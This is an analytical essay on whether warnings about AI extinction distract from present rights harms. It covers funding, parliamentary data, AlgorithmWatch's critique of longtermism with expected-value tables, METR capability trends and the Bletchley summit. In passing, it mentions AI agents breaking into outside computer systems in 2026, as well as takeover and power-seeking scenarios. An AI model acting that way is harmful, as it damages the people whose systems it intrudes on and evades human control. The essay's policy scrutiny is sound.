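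Individual grants from 2023 follow the same pattern. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its previous large grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so these may partly reflect earlier priorities. But they show that the warnings did not cause an immediate funding crisis for some of the best-known critics.

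Coefficient Giving says it is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. So its safety grants do not seem to have reduced its giving to other causes, and a donor with those interests might never have funded a campaign against facial recognition.

A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Even if no rights group has lost funding, safety organisations can now hire more staff, commission more research and attend more meetings with officials. Rights groups could then become a smaller part of the debate while their budgets grow. Funding totals alone cannot show whether this has happened in Brussels.

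Rights funders also spend some money competing with stories about powerful AI. In 2026 the European AI & Society Fund complained that Anthropic had greatly increased its valuation while warning how dangerous its Mythos model was. The fund opened a €2 million programme, described in its *Building Narrative Power*, to help organisations tell different stories about AI, with grants of up to €150,000. The grants are for work on data centres, jobs and young people's lives, so the money still goes towards present concerns. One could call the programme a cost of the extinction debate, although the fund's complaint also covers Elon Musk's promises about life on other planets.

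### Lawmakers' time and choices

National parliaments have talked more about AI's effects on work since the extinction warnings began. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, 17 of them in EU countries, between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that touched on AI or automation rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Among those speeches, the share that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Work here includes job losses, skills, productivity and the surveillance of employees.

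That is hard to reconcile with a general neglect of present concerns. But most of the speeches did not call for protection. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved promoting or investing in AI, and only 21.8% involved regulation or restriction. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented AI as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of their speeches that took a clear view of its effects. If something is keeping workers' protection off the agenda, hope for economic growth is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

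Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about existential risk, so their data cannot show whether such talk displaced other topics. They also left out the European Parliament, which shapes much of the law that concerns the rights groups.

The EU's recent changes to the AI Act fit the same explanation. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). People whom these systems treat unfairly will wait longer for protection. Such a delay would be expected if talk of extinction distracted from present harms, but the European AI & Society Fund attributes it to a push for deregulation and does not blame concern about extinction.

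American examples mostly count against the claim as well. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the extinction debate, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that the bill overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. Swoboda and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that politicians can still deal with present harms. However, legislators also spent time on the vetoed bill, and its failure does not show what else they might have done with that time.

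*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic about AI hype, as saying that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He separates the feared effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the feared effect on the coalitions that lobby for new policies, and thinks neither has happened. In his view, people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since the executive order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His opinion carries some weight because he used to hold the opposite one, but his main example is American.

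Some politicians have tried not to let talk of extinction distract them from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not keep policymakers from more immediate problems. Other politicians raise both subjects together. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable in the US House of Representatives where discussion turned to existential fears, but members also asked about pornographic fakes and about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. This was only one meeting, so it shows little about how Congress divides its time.

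The first AI Safety Summit is better evidence for the groups' view, since its agenda focused heavily on catastrophic risks. They can also point to who was invited to US Senate hearings on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied a series of these hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Yet senators might have invited the same executives to talk about jobs or elections, so the guest list is not evidence that extinction warnings caused the imbalance.

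No study in this debate has compared how European officials divided their time before and after spring 2023, so the claim that talk of extinction draws lawmakers' attention away from present harms remains largely untested. For groups whose main aim is binding law, this is the most important part of the argument. A researcher could test it by asking the Commission how many people it assigned to frontier models and where they had worked before, or by interviewing the civil servants who prepared national AI laws about what they put aside.

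### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction claim as a formal argument. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and also has a post at KU Leuven in Belgium. The others work at universities and business or military schools in Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland. The institute has an interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to check the reasoning with some care.

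The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk is a distraction.

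For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down risks.

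They find little evidence that companies mainly talk about the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would be unlikely to do that, though it might want to control who talked about it.

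Swoboda and colleagues then dispute the assumption that attention is fixed, so that paying more to one danger means paying less to another. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve nothing. A regulator with a small staff would have to choose between these priorities.

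Their conclusion that the argument is "largely unsupported" is fair but limited. Critics have often asserted the distraction claim without evidence. But the formal version is easier to refute than what most critics believe, because it requires all four effects. A critic could be right if only one of them occurred, for instance if executives gained influence over a single important law. The evidence about politicians also comes mainly from the United States. Swoboda and colleagues take some of their evidence from the 2023 analysis, so the two works do not independently confirm each other.

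### Can governments deal with both?

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied in *TIME* to the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that present and future harms have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. A US health system, for example, wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending as a measure of need. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them in the past. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which tempts organisations to release or adopt systems before checking them properly.

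They propose four remedies that could each reduce both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI developers, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social impacts. They accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, but think there is plenty of room for cooperation.

The common causes explain some present harms better than others. The health algorithm failed to do what its designers wanted. Facial recognition at a demonstration can violate people's rights while doing exactly what the police want, and making the system more reliable could make the violation worse. An audit that only checks whether a system works as intended would miss this. Brauner and Chan also show only that governments could tackle both kinds of harm, not that they will.

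Brauner and Chan, like the 2023 analysis, compare AI with the environment. They point out that governments have to deal with air pollution and natural disasters now while also preventing worse climate change later. The comparison is more tentative in the 2023 analysis. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people think climate change has taken too much attention from it. But rich countries began to care about the climate after they had brought air pollution under better control, and poor countries never forgot about pollution. This history is too mixed to predict what will happen with AI.

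The 2023 analysis ends with doubt about whether the question is important. It argues that governments should spend time on extinction risk if the risk is substantial, even if other work gets somewhat less attention, and hardly any time if the risk is tiny, whether or not it distracts from something else. On this view, people who argue about distraction mostly disagree about how big the risks are, and would do better to discuss that directly.

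This is right about what governments should do, since judging whether attention is wasted requires some view of the danger it went to. But rights groups still have to decide how to use their staff's time. EDRi's office is small, so when its staff spend a week on a frontier-AI summit, they lose a week of work on police surveillance, however likely extinction is.

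## Why does AlgorithmWatch reject longtermist arguments about AI?

AlgorithmWatch objects to longtermism mainly because it can let speculative calculations about the far future outweigh the rights of people alive today. Michele Loi made this argument in the group's September 2025 position paper, which he wrote with Müller and Spielkamp.

The three concede several points to longtermists. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that the present generation should try to leave future people a decent world. They are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods. They even think Anthropic and OpenAI are right to prioritize testing whether models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

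AlgorithmWatch defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that lowering the chance of extinction counts for more than building a hospital. Philosophers call this strong longtermism, and the criticism mostly doesn't apply to people who only think that governments should look further ahead. AlgorithmWatch objects that longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable, attach numbers to things nobody can measure, and present a disputed moral view as neutral.

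### Technological determinism

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people begin by giving artificial general intelligence some probability and end by planning as though it were certain. They then treat its arrival as a fixed condition for policy, when they should treat it as an outcome that a society may promote or avoid. Governments discuss how to align superintelligence with human values and stop asking what kinds of AI people want, or who should build them. Energy is one of their examples. Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate would far outweigh the energy it uses. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if AI-designed fusion power comes too late, or does nothing about the water that data centres consume.

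The charge of determinism fits some of the people they quote better than others. Sam Altman wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers close to effective altruism, claimed only that current trends in AI would have to more or less stop for business to go on as usual, which leaves open whether somebody could stop those trends. A footnote gives Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, as an example of determinism. But in the essay it cites, he wanted to shut AI development down, which would make no sense if he thought superintelligence would come whatever people did.

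Measurements from late 2026 give the trends some support. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If that doubling rate continued, the 27 hours would grow tenfold in another year, to nearly seven working weeks.

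Extrapolating like this is risky. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks real work is much messier than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that the task lengths estimated from METR's trend are 33 times those of the tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company, at an 80% success rate. For Google the ratio is 41.

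Forecasters also underestimate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR reported 27 hours, which suggests that her original guess was fairly good, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

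A trend can suggest what is coming without proving that it must come. This one depends on chips, electricity, investment and permission to train larger models, all of which governments can influence. Someone can therefore agree with AlgorithmWatch that superintelligence is avoidable and still want to prepare in case it is developed.

The public also can't check some of the most important evidence. Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This lends some support to AlgorithmWatch's complaint that citizens have too little say over how the technology develops.

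### Expected value and future people

The objection about false precision mainly concerns how longtermists use expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives saved.

The best-known longtermist calculation, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), compares spending on AI safety with spending on mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Every $100 then saves an expected trillion lives under their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future people, and an expected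 hundred under their most restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>.

If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as it would save if spent on mosquito nets. This result therefore depends on whether future generations are counted, as AlgorithmWatch says.

They don't always decide it. Suppose action A is certain to save a million living people, while action B lowers the risk of human extinction. Assume 10<sup>15</sup> people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that extinction would kill everyone alive. The table gives the expected number of lives each action saves.

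| Action | Counting 10<sup>15</sup> future people | Counting only the 8 billion alive |
|---|---|---|
| A: saves a million living people | 1 million | 1 million |
| B, if it cuts extinction risk by one in a million | 1 billion | 8,000 |
| B, if it cuts extinction risk by one percentage point | 10 trillion | 80 million |

If B cuts the risk by one in a million, it is a thousand times better than A when future people count, but 125 times worse when only living people do. If B cuts the risk by a whole percentage point, it is better than A whether or not future people count. When only living people count, A and B are equally good if B cuts the risk by one in 8,000.

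AlgorithmWatch's objection is strong against anyone who defends a minuscule reduction in risk by pointing to quadrillions of possible people. It doesn't apply to a safety researcher who thinks the risk of extinction is several per cent and that a particular measure, such as keeping a dangerous model off the market, would lower it by one percentage point. Such a researcher need not care about future generations, because that reduction would save 80 million living people in expectation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp blur the difference between these two arguments when they illustrate the problem with "even a 1% chance" of something that affects endless generations.

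The comparison with mosquito nets also depends on how big the risk is. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from human-level AI at 5%. At that level, $100 would save 0.4 living people, sixteen times as many as mosquito nets. At a risk of about 0.3%, the two would save the same number. These estimates still rely on their guess about what $1 billion can achieve, and they exaggerate the benefit to living people, many of whom would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Greaves and MacAskill also wrote when the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus spent less than $30 million a year on it. That funder, now Coefficient Giving, has since given far more, so the next $100 probably achieves less.

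### Safety without longtermism

Some philosophers who sympathise with longtermism agree that it is a bad guide for governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley write that the longtermist argument "overshoots". It would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept those sacrifices.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, applies the cost-benefit method that US agencies use for road safety. Its proposed package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. The paper assumes that the package would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.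 At $7 million a life, and after a steep discount because the benefit comes later, those lives are worth $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

Shulman and Thornley only sketch a defence of their most important figure, the 0.1 percentage points. They also expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion, and they allot much more of the package to pandemics. Their argument therefore supports preventing catastrophes in general more strongly than it supports any particular AI policy.

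An argument that leaves out future generations can still favour taking a large risk with AI. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), whose earlier work did much to establish existential risk as a research subject, counts only people who are alive today. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. Launching it would then increase life expectancy unless the chance of killing everybody was above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also finds that a delay of a few years is often worthwhile if AI becomes safer in the meantime.

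This calculation illustrates what worries AlgorithmWatch. It derives an exact-looking limit from the assumption that AI can end ageing, though nobody knows whether it can. It also leaves out whether anyone may take such a gamble with other people's lives, the first question a human-rights lawyer would ask.

### Can personal estimates guide policy?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp point out that surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgements, and that longtermists put these judgements into formulas that work best with observed frequencies. Tossing a coin a thousand times gives a frequency of heads, but human extinction can happen only once, so it has no frequency to observe.

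The judgements are indeed unstable. In a 2021 draft, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%. Shulman and Thornley, who rely on such figures, acknowledge that machine-learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions were worded slightly differently.

Still, a government that refused to use personal estimates could hardly plan for anything new. A full-scale nuclear war, for example, has no past frequency to draw on. Shulman and Thornley suggest looking at statistical models, technical trends and near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. AlgorithmWatch's own methods also need judgement. An official who assesses a new welfare system has to estimate how likely it is to discriminate before anyone uses it, and the AI Act defines risk as the combination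 of the probability of harm and its severity.

A sensible test is how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the example of A and B, a government that expects B to cut the risk by one percentage point could be overestimating the cut by a factor of almost 80, and B would still save more living people. If it expects a cut of one in 5,000, it doesn't really know which action is better.

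Strong longtermism does less well on this test. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary, but reply that numbers low enough to defeat their argument would be unreasonable. They count their cost-effectiveness figures and what they call fanaticism among the weakest points in their case. The worry about fanaticism is that expected value favours a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people over saving a thousand people for certain, although the gamble will almost certainly save nobody. They think spending by a whole society avoids this problem, because a one-in-100,000 effect is larger than many risks people already take precautions against, but they are less sure about an individual donor.

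### From rights abuses to catastrophe

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. They describe a chain in which human-rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to coordinate, and the world can't deal with an existential threat when one appears. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, though they admit the argument needs empirical research.

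Parts of the chain are plausible. For example, a government that spies on journalists is less likely to hear about an unsafe model in time. But all three steps have to happen, and if each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. AI takeover scenarios also require several steps, so a fair comparison would need probability estimates for both, and AlgorithmWatch distrusts such estimates.

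Longtermists also write about politics. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligent AI to crush rebellions and make his ideology permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among their main challenges, as a footnote in AlgorithmWatch's paper acknowledges. AlgorithmWatch differs mainly in that it starts from abuses that are already happening. Because it puts rights first, it can object to wrongful surveillance without arguing that it threatens civilisation's survival.

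### A review of 81 papers

The best outside support for AlgorithmWatch comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers in Switzerland and Germany. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for articles on AI and existential risk. They found 233 articles, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 after checking abstracts and 81 after full reading. At least two of the three read each article.

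Bareis and colleagues found that calculations of probabilities and dates were very common in the articles. One article estimated a 5% chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years. Another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and a third speculated that language-model agents could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make the writers look like experts who can calculate the future. Almost none of the articles discussed the chips, investment, ownership or politics on which AI depends. Many also compared machines with humans, and a considerable share relied on ideas such as machine consciousness without showing how a machine could become conscious.

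This supports the objections about determinism and false precision, but the evidence has limits. Bareis and colleagues seldom count how many articles share a fault, so "many" could mean twenty or sixty. They searched for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "human extinction", which tend to appear in the most speculative writing. They left out preprints and company reports, where much technical safety research appears, and they acknowledge that critics of existential risk also seem to publish elsewhere. They searched almost two years before AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026.

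They also go too far when they conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible dangers that deserve priority, because a badly argued warning can still be true. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk make other causes, such as poverty or climate change, relatively more attractive.

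One of the 81 articles comes close to AlgorithmWatch's approach. In it, Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that long-term AI safety should protect basic rights, such as the right to life and the right not to be tortured. Their proposal could apply to today's self-driving cars and recommendation systems as well as to future machines.

### Rights as side-constraints

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp call the political neutrality of plans to prevent extinction an illusion. Such plans can seem neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. A formula can easily include a trillion future lives but has no obvious place for dignity or justice. These values may be just as valid, but they lose influence because they are hard to count.

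They prefer to treat rights as side-constraints, an idea they take from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. A side-constraint limits what someone may do in pursuit of any goal. If preventing torture were only a goal, a government could torture one prisoner to save five other people from torture. A side-constraint against torture would forbid this, however much good would follow.

Suppose that in a third action, C, the police secretly read everybody's messages to find people who might misuse AI, and this cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 10<sup>15</sup> future people, C is worth a billion expected lives, so someone who only adds up expected lives would have to approve of it. Someone who treats privacy as a side-constraint would refuse. But action B might consist only of paying for research. A and B would then both be acceptable ways to spend money, and side-constraints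 would not settle the choice between them.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to critics who reject consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. They argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint rules it out and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They think decisions about donations and careers usually meet these conditions. They accept that torture may always be wrong, and deny that good long-term results could justify the guillotine in the French Revolution.

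Loi, Müller and Spielkamp answer in a footnote that Greaves and MacAskill still treat people as bearers of value and not as ends in themselves. That is a real disagreement, but they don't identify which of the conditions fails. A more specific objection is that a tiny benefit to each of very many people cannot outweigh saving some people from death. Greaves and MacAskill respond that citizens may have a duty to vote, or to fight in a just war, even though each person who benefits gains very little. They concede that nobody in their examples gives up a chance to save many identified people, which choosing B over A might involve.

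AlgorithmWatch also has reason to worry that enormous stakes could override side-constraints such as rights. *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Greaves and MacAskill's principle "extremely modest" because moderate opponents of consequentialism already let some emergencies override serious constraints. But if 10<sup>15</sup> lives are always at stake, there is always an emergency that could override any right.

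The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans torture without exception but allows proportionate limits on privacy. A large, well-supported risk could therefore justify some monitoring of AI developers or their customers, though an estimate of hypothetical future lives would be poor evidence that the monitoring was necessary. Budgets can also raise rights issues, because states have to provide courts and effective remedies. For example, a government could violate people's rights by closing its data-protection authority to pay for AI safety research.

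The appearance of neutrality may also bring influence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp give the example of Max Katz, who began working with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022 through a fellowship from Open Philanthropy. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. This is evidence of access, but Loi, Müller and Spielkamp don't report what Katz advised or whether his advice changed any policy.

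### AlgorithmWatch's alternative

AlgorithmWatch wants to set priorities based on rights, evidence and the people AI affects. In its impact assessments, it compares risks systematically, includes people with different views and states the method's limits. It also does local research. In its election tests, for example, it found that language models' safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates, a problem that a general test designed in California would probably miss. Its journalists have investigated how data centres affect European communities and the conditions of workers who train AI.

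The paper is vaguer about frontier models. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp promise "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" but do not specify which tests a model should pass, who should run them or who could stop a release. No community has experienced a permanent loss of control of AI, so none can testify about it in the way that people who live near a data centre can testify about their water supply.

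The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them could still give AlgorithmWatch a strong reason to care about extinction. If a few companies expose everyone to a risk of death, everyone is affected and hardly anyone has had a say. This argument rests on the right to life of people alive today and does not depend on an estimate of how many people will live in the future.

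Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermist methods dominate. That is too pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit, in politics, to policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and that voters would accept. AlgorithmWatch would still object to any test that let a large enough benefit excuse violating basic rights, but the two sides could discuss most safety measures without mentioning the far future.

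## What did the groups object to at Bletchley and the summits after it?

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The groups' main objections were that the government had invited too few people who live with the present harms of AI and had built the agenda around remote dangers. The focus gradually shifted from safety to innovation and investment at the later summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), but the groups' complaints hardly changed.

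The summits are therefore a rough test of the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from rights. If it did, rights should have regained some attention once governments turned to other subjects.

### The letter to Rishi Sunak

Three British organisations coordinated an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and released it on 30 October 2023. They were Open Rights Group; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which brings together 48 unions; and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The TUC, which published the full text, said more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it.

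Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International signed the letter, so at least four EDRi members supported it, counting Open Rights Group. The coordinators' announcements name only some signatories, and neither EDRi nor AlgorithmWatch is among those named. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, as did many trade unions, including the European Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 45 million members. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names as signatories Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's own AI Council.

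The letter first criticises the guest list, saying that Sunak had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". It then criticises the agenda as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", and adds that the companies building these systems also wanted to shape the rules. It calls for attention instead to harms such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions based on postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predictive policing. It also says that a few big technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

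The letter is milder than what AlgorithmWatch and Access Now had written that spring. It calls existential risks remote rather than imaginary, and doesn't accuse anyone of inventing them to distract the public. A text that teachers' unions, journalists and a former government adviser all have to accept will naturally be more cautious than one group's press release.

The letter also claims that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". It gives no argument for this, but the claim is plausible for institutions. An authority that inspects the software employers use to dismiss people needs technical staff, access to documents and the power to order a halt, and so does one that supervises frontier models. The claim is weaker for technical knowledge, because years of experience with loan decisions would not prepare an inspector to judge whether a model can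 help someone make a pathogen.

The letter got a lot of publicity. The organisers' list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for a single week, including the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press and the BBC's main evening news. Most entries referred to the letter or its press material. Many journalists who had come to cover a summit about catastrophic risk also reported that workers were losing their jobs to algorithms. Without the summit, a letter about algorithmic management would probably have interested fewer editors.

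### What Amnesty and ARTICLE 19 added

Amnesty International UK and ARTICLE 19 also published their own statements criticising the British government's use of AI. In Amnesty's statement, Damini Satija pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI tools to "clamp down" on benefit fraud only a week before the summit. She said he had completely neglected research on how such systems discriminate and how often officials misuse them.

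ARTICLE 19 called on the British government to stop mass surveillance and remove systems already in use. The policing minister had been pressing police leaders in England and Wales to double their use of retrospective facial recognition, which looks for a suspect's face in stored images. He also wanted more live facial recognition. ARTICLE 19 saw this as evidence that the government had already chosen a kind of AI governance that did not put human rights first.

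These criticisms do not depend on how likely extinction is. Even if Sunak was right to worry about frontier models, the agenda suited him, because it focused on what a few companies might build and left out what his own ministries and police forces were doing.

### Who attended

The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), only partly supports the complaint about invitations. It names 40 companies and industry groups; 46 universities, research bodies and civil society organisations; 27 foreign governments; and seven international organisations. Companies were therefore not a majority of those listed. The list does not show how many people each organisation sent, or who spoke.

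The AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation attended Bletchley even though both had signed the letter. Other critics of the industry there included the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. About as many places went to safety advocates, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and their funder Open Philanthropy.

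But the list contains no trade union, so the letter was right that workers' representatives had no seat. It also omits Europe's main digital-rights groups, including EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty, ARTICLE 19, Privacy International and Open Rights Group.

After the Bletchley summit, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty wrote in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* that no human rights groups had been in the room and that the few civil society guests had received last-minute invitations. The first claim is slightly overstated, because the guest list included the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties online, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an official African body. It is accurate if they meant large campaigning organisations such as Amnesty.

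Summit hosts have consistently set aside the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society, according to *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 review of the summits by four people who work on AI accountability in the United States and India. Amba Kak, the head of AI Now, was one of those few at Bletchley. She told heads of government and company executives there that they risked entrenching the dominance of a handful of private companies (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak, 2023). The leaders therefore heard the argument about corporate power from an American institute, not from a European group or a union.

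The government could also point to its consultation before the summit. A ministerial statement that the UK Parliament published a week after the summit says that officials had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders. Organisations such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute hosted discussions beforehand. This was better than no consultation, but it didn't give the people consulted a chance to reply to chief executives at the summit itself.

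### Sunak's reasons

Sunak explained his choice of subject in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly, he said that people didn't need to worry about existential risk yet, but that the damage would be so grave if such a catastrophe happened that he wanted the summit to focus on the risk and produce the first international statement on the nature of these risks. He also noted that only the companies developing the technology were testing its safety. He wanted to build up testing inside government, for which Britain had already set aside £100 million.

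Holding one summit on frontier AI was reasonable because hardly any government could examine an advanced model in 2023. Data-protection authorities, courts and equality bodies, by contrast, already dealt with some of the harms in the letter, at least in principle.

Sunak's position on legislation gave the groups a better argument. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This may be true of loss of control, but it is much less convincing for welfare systems and facial recognition, which people had studied for years. In the speech as Computer Weekly reports it, Sunak did not separate the two. A government that treats all of AI as too poorly understood to regulate will also delay rules it could write today.

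### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the EU issued the summit's main document, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It mentions human rights three times. It also lists fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the issues for governments to address, and calls all of them "critically important" and urgent. It states that AI already affects housing, employment, education and justice, and poses significant risks in those areas too.

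The declaration only then turns to frontier AI and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Its main examples are misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Cybersecurity no longer looks like a remote concern, since AI agents broke into outside computer systems less than three years after the declaration.

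The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration called both frontier risks and problems such as bias and privacy urgent, but both parts of their agenda for future work concern frontier AI. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and develop policies in response, including tests and more transparency from companies. The declaration contains no comparable plan for bias or privacy.

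Nolan and Maryam welcomed the references to rights but feared they were "lip service", because the declaration does not mention governments' existing obligations under international human rights law. They are right about the omission, and whether a declaration mentions those obligations is a fair test of its seriousness. A government that promises to "protect human rights" in a declaration takes on no new obligation, but citing the treaties it has ratified would at least have tied the promise to law a court can apply.

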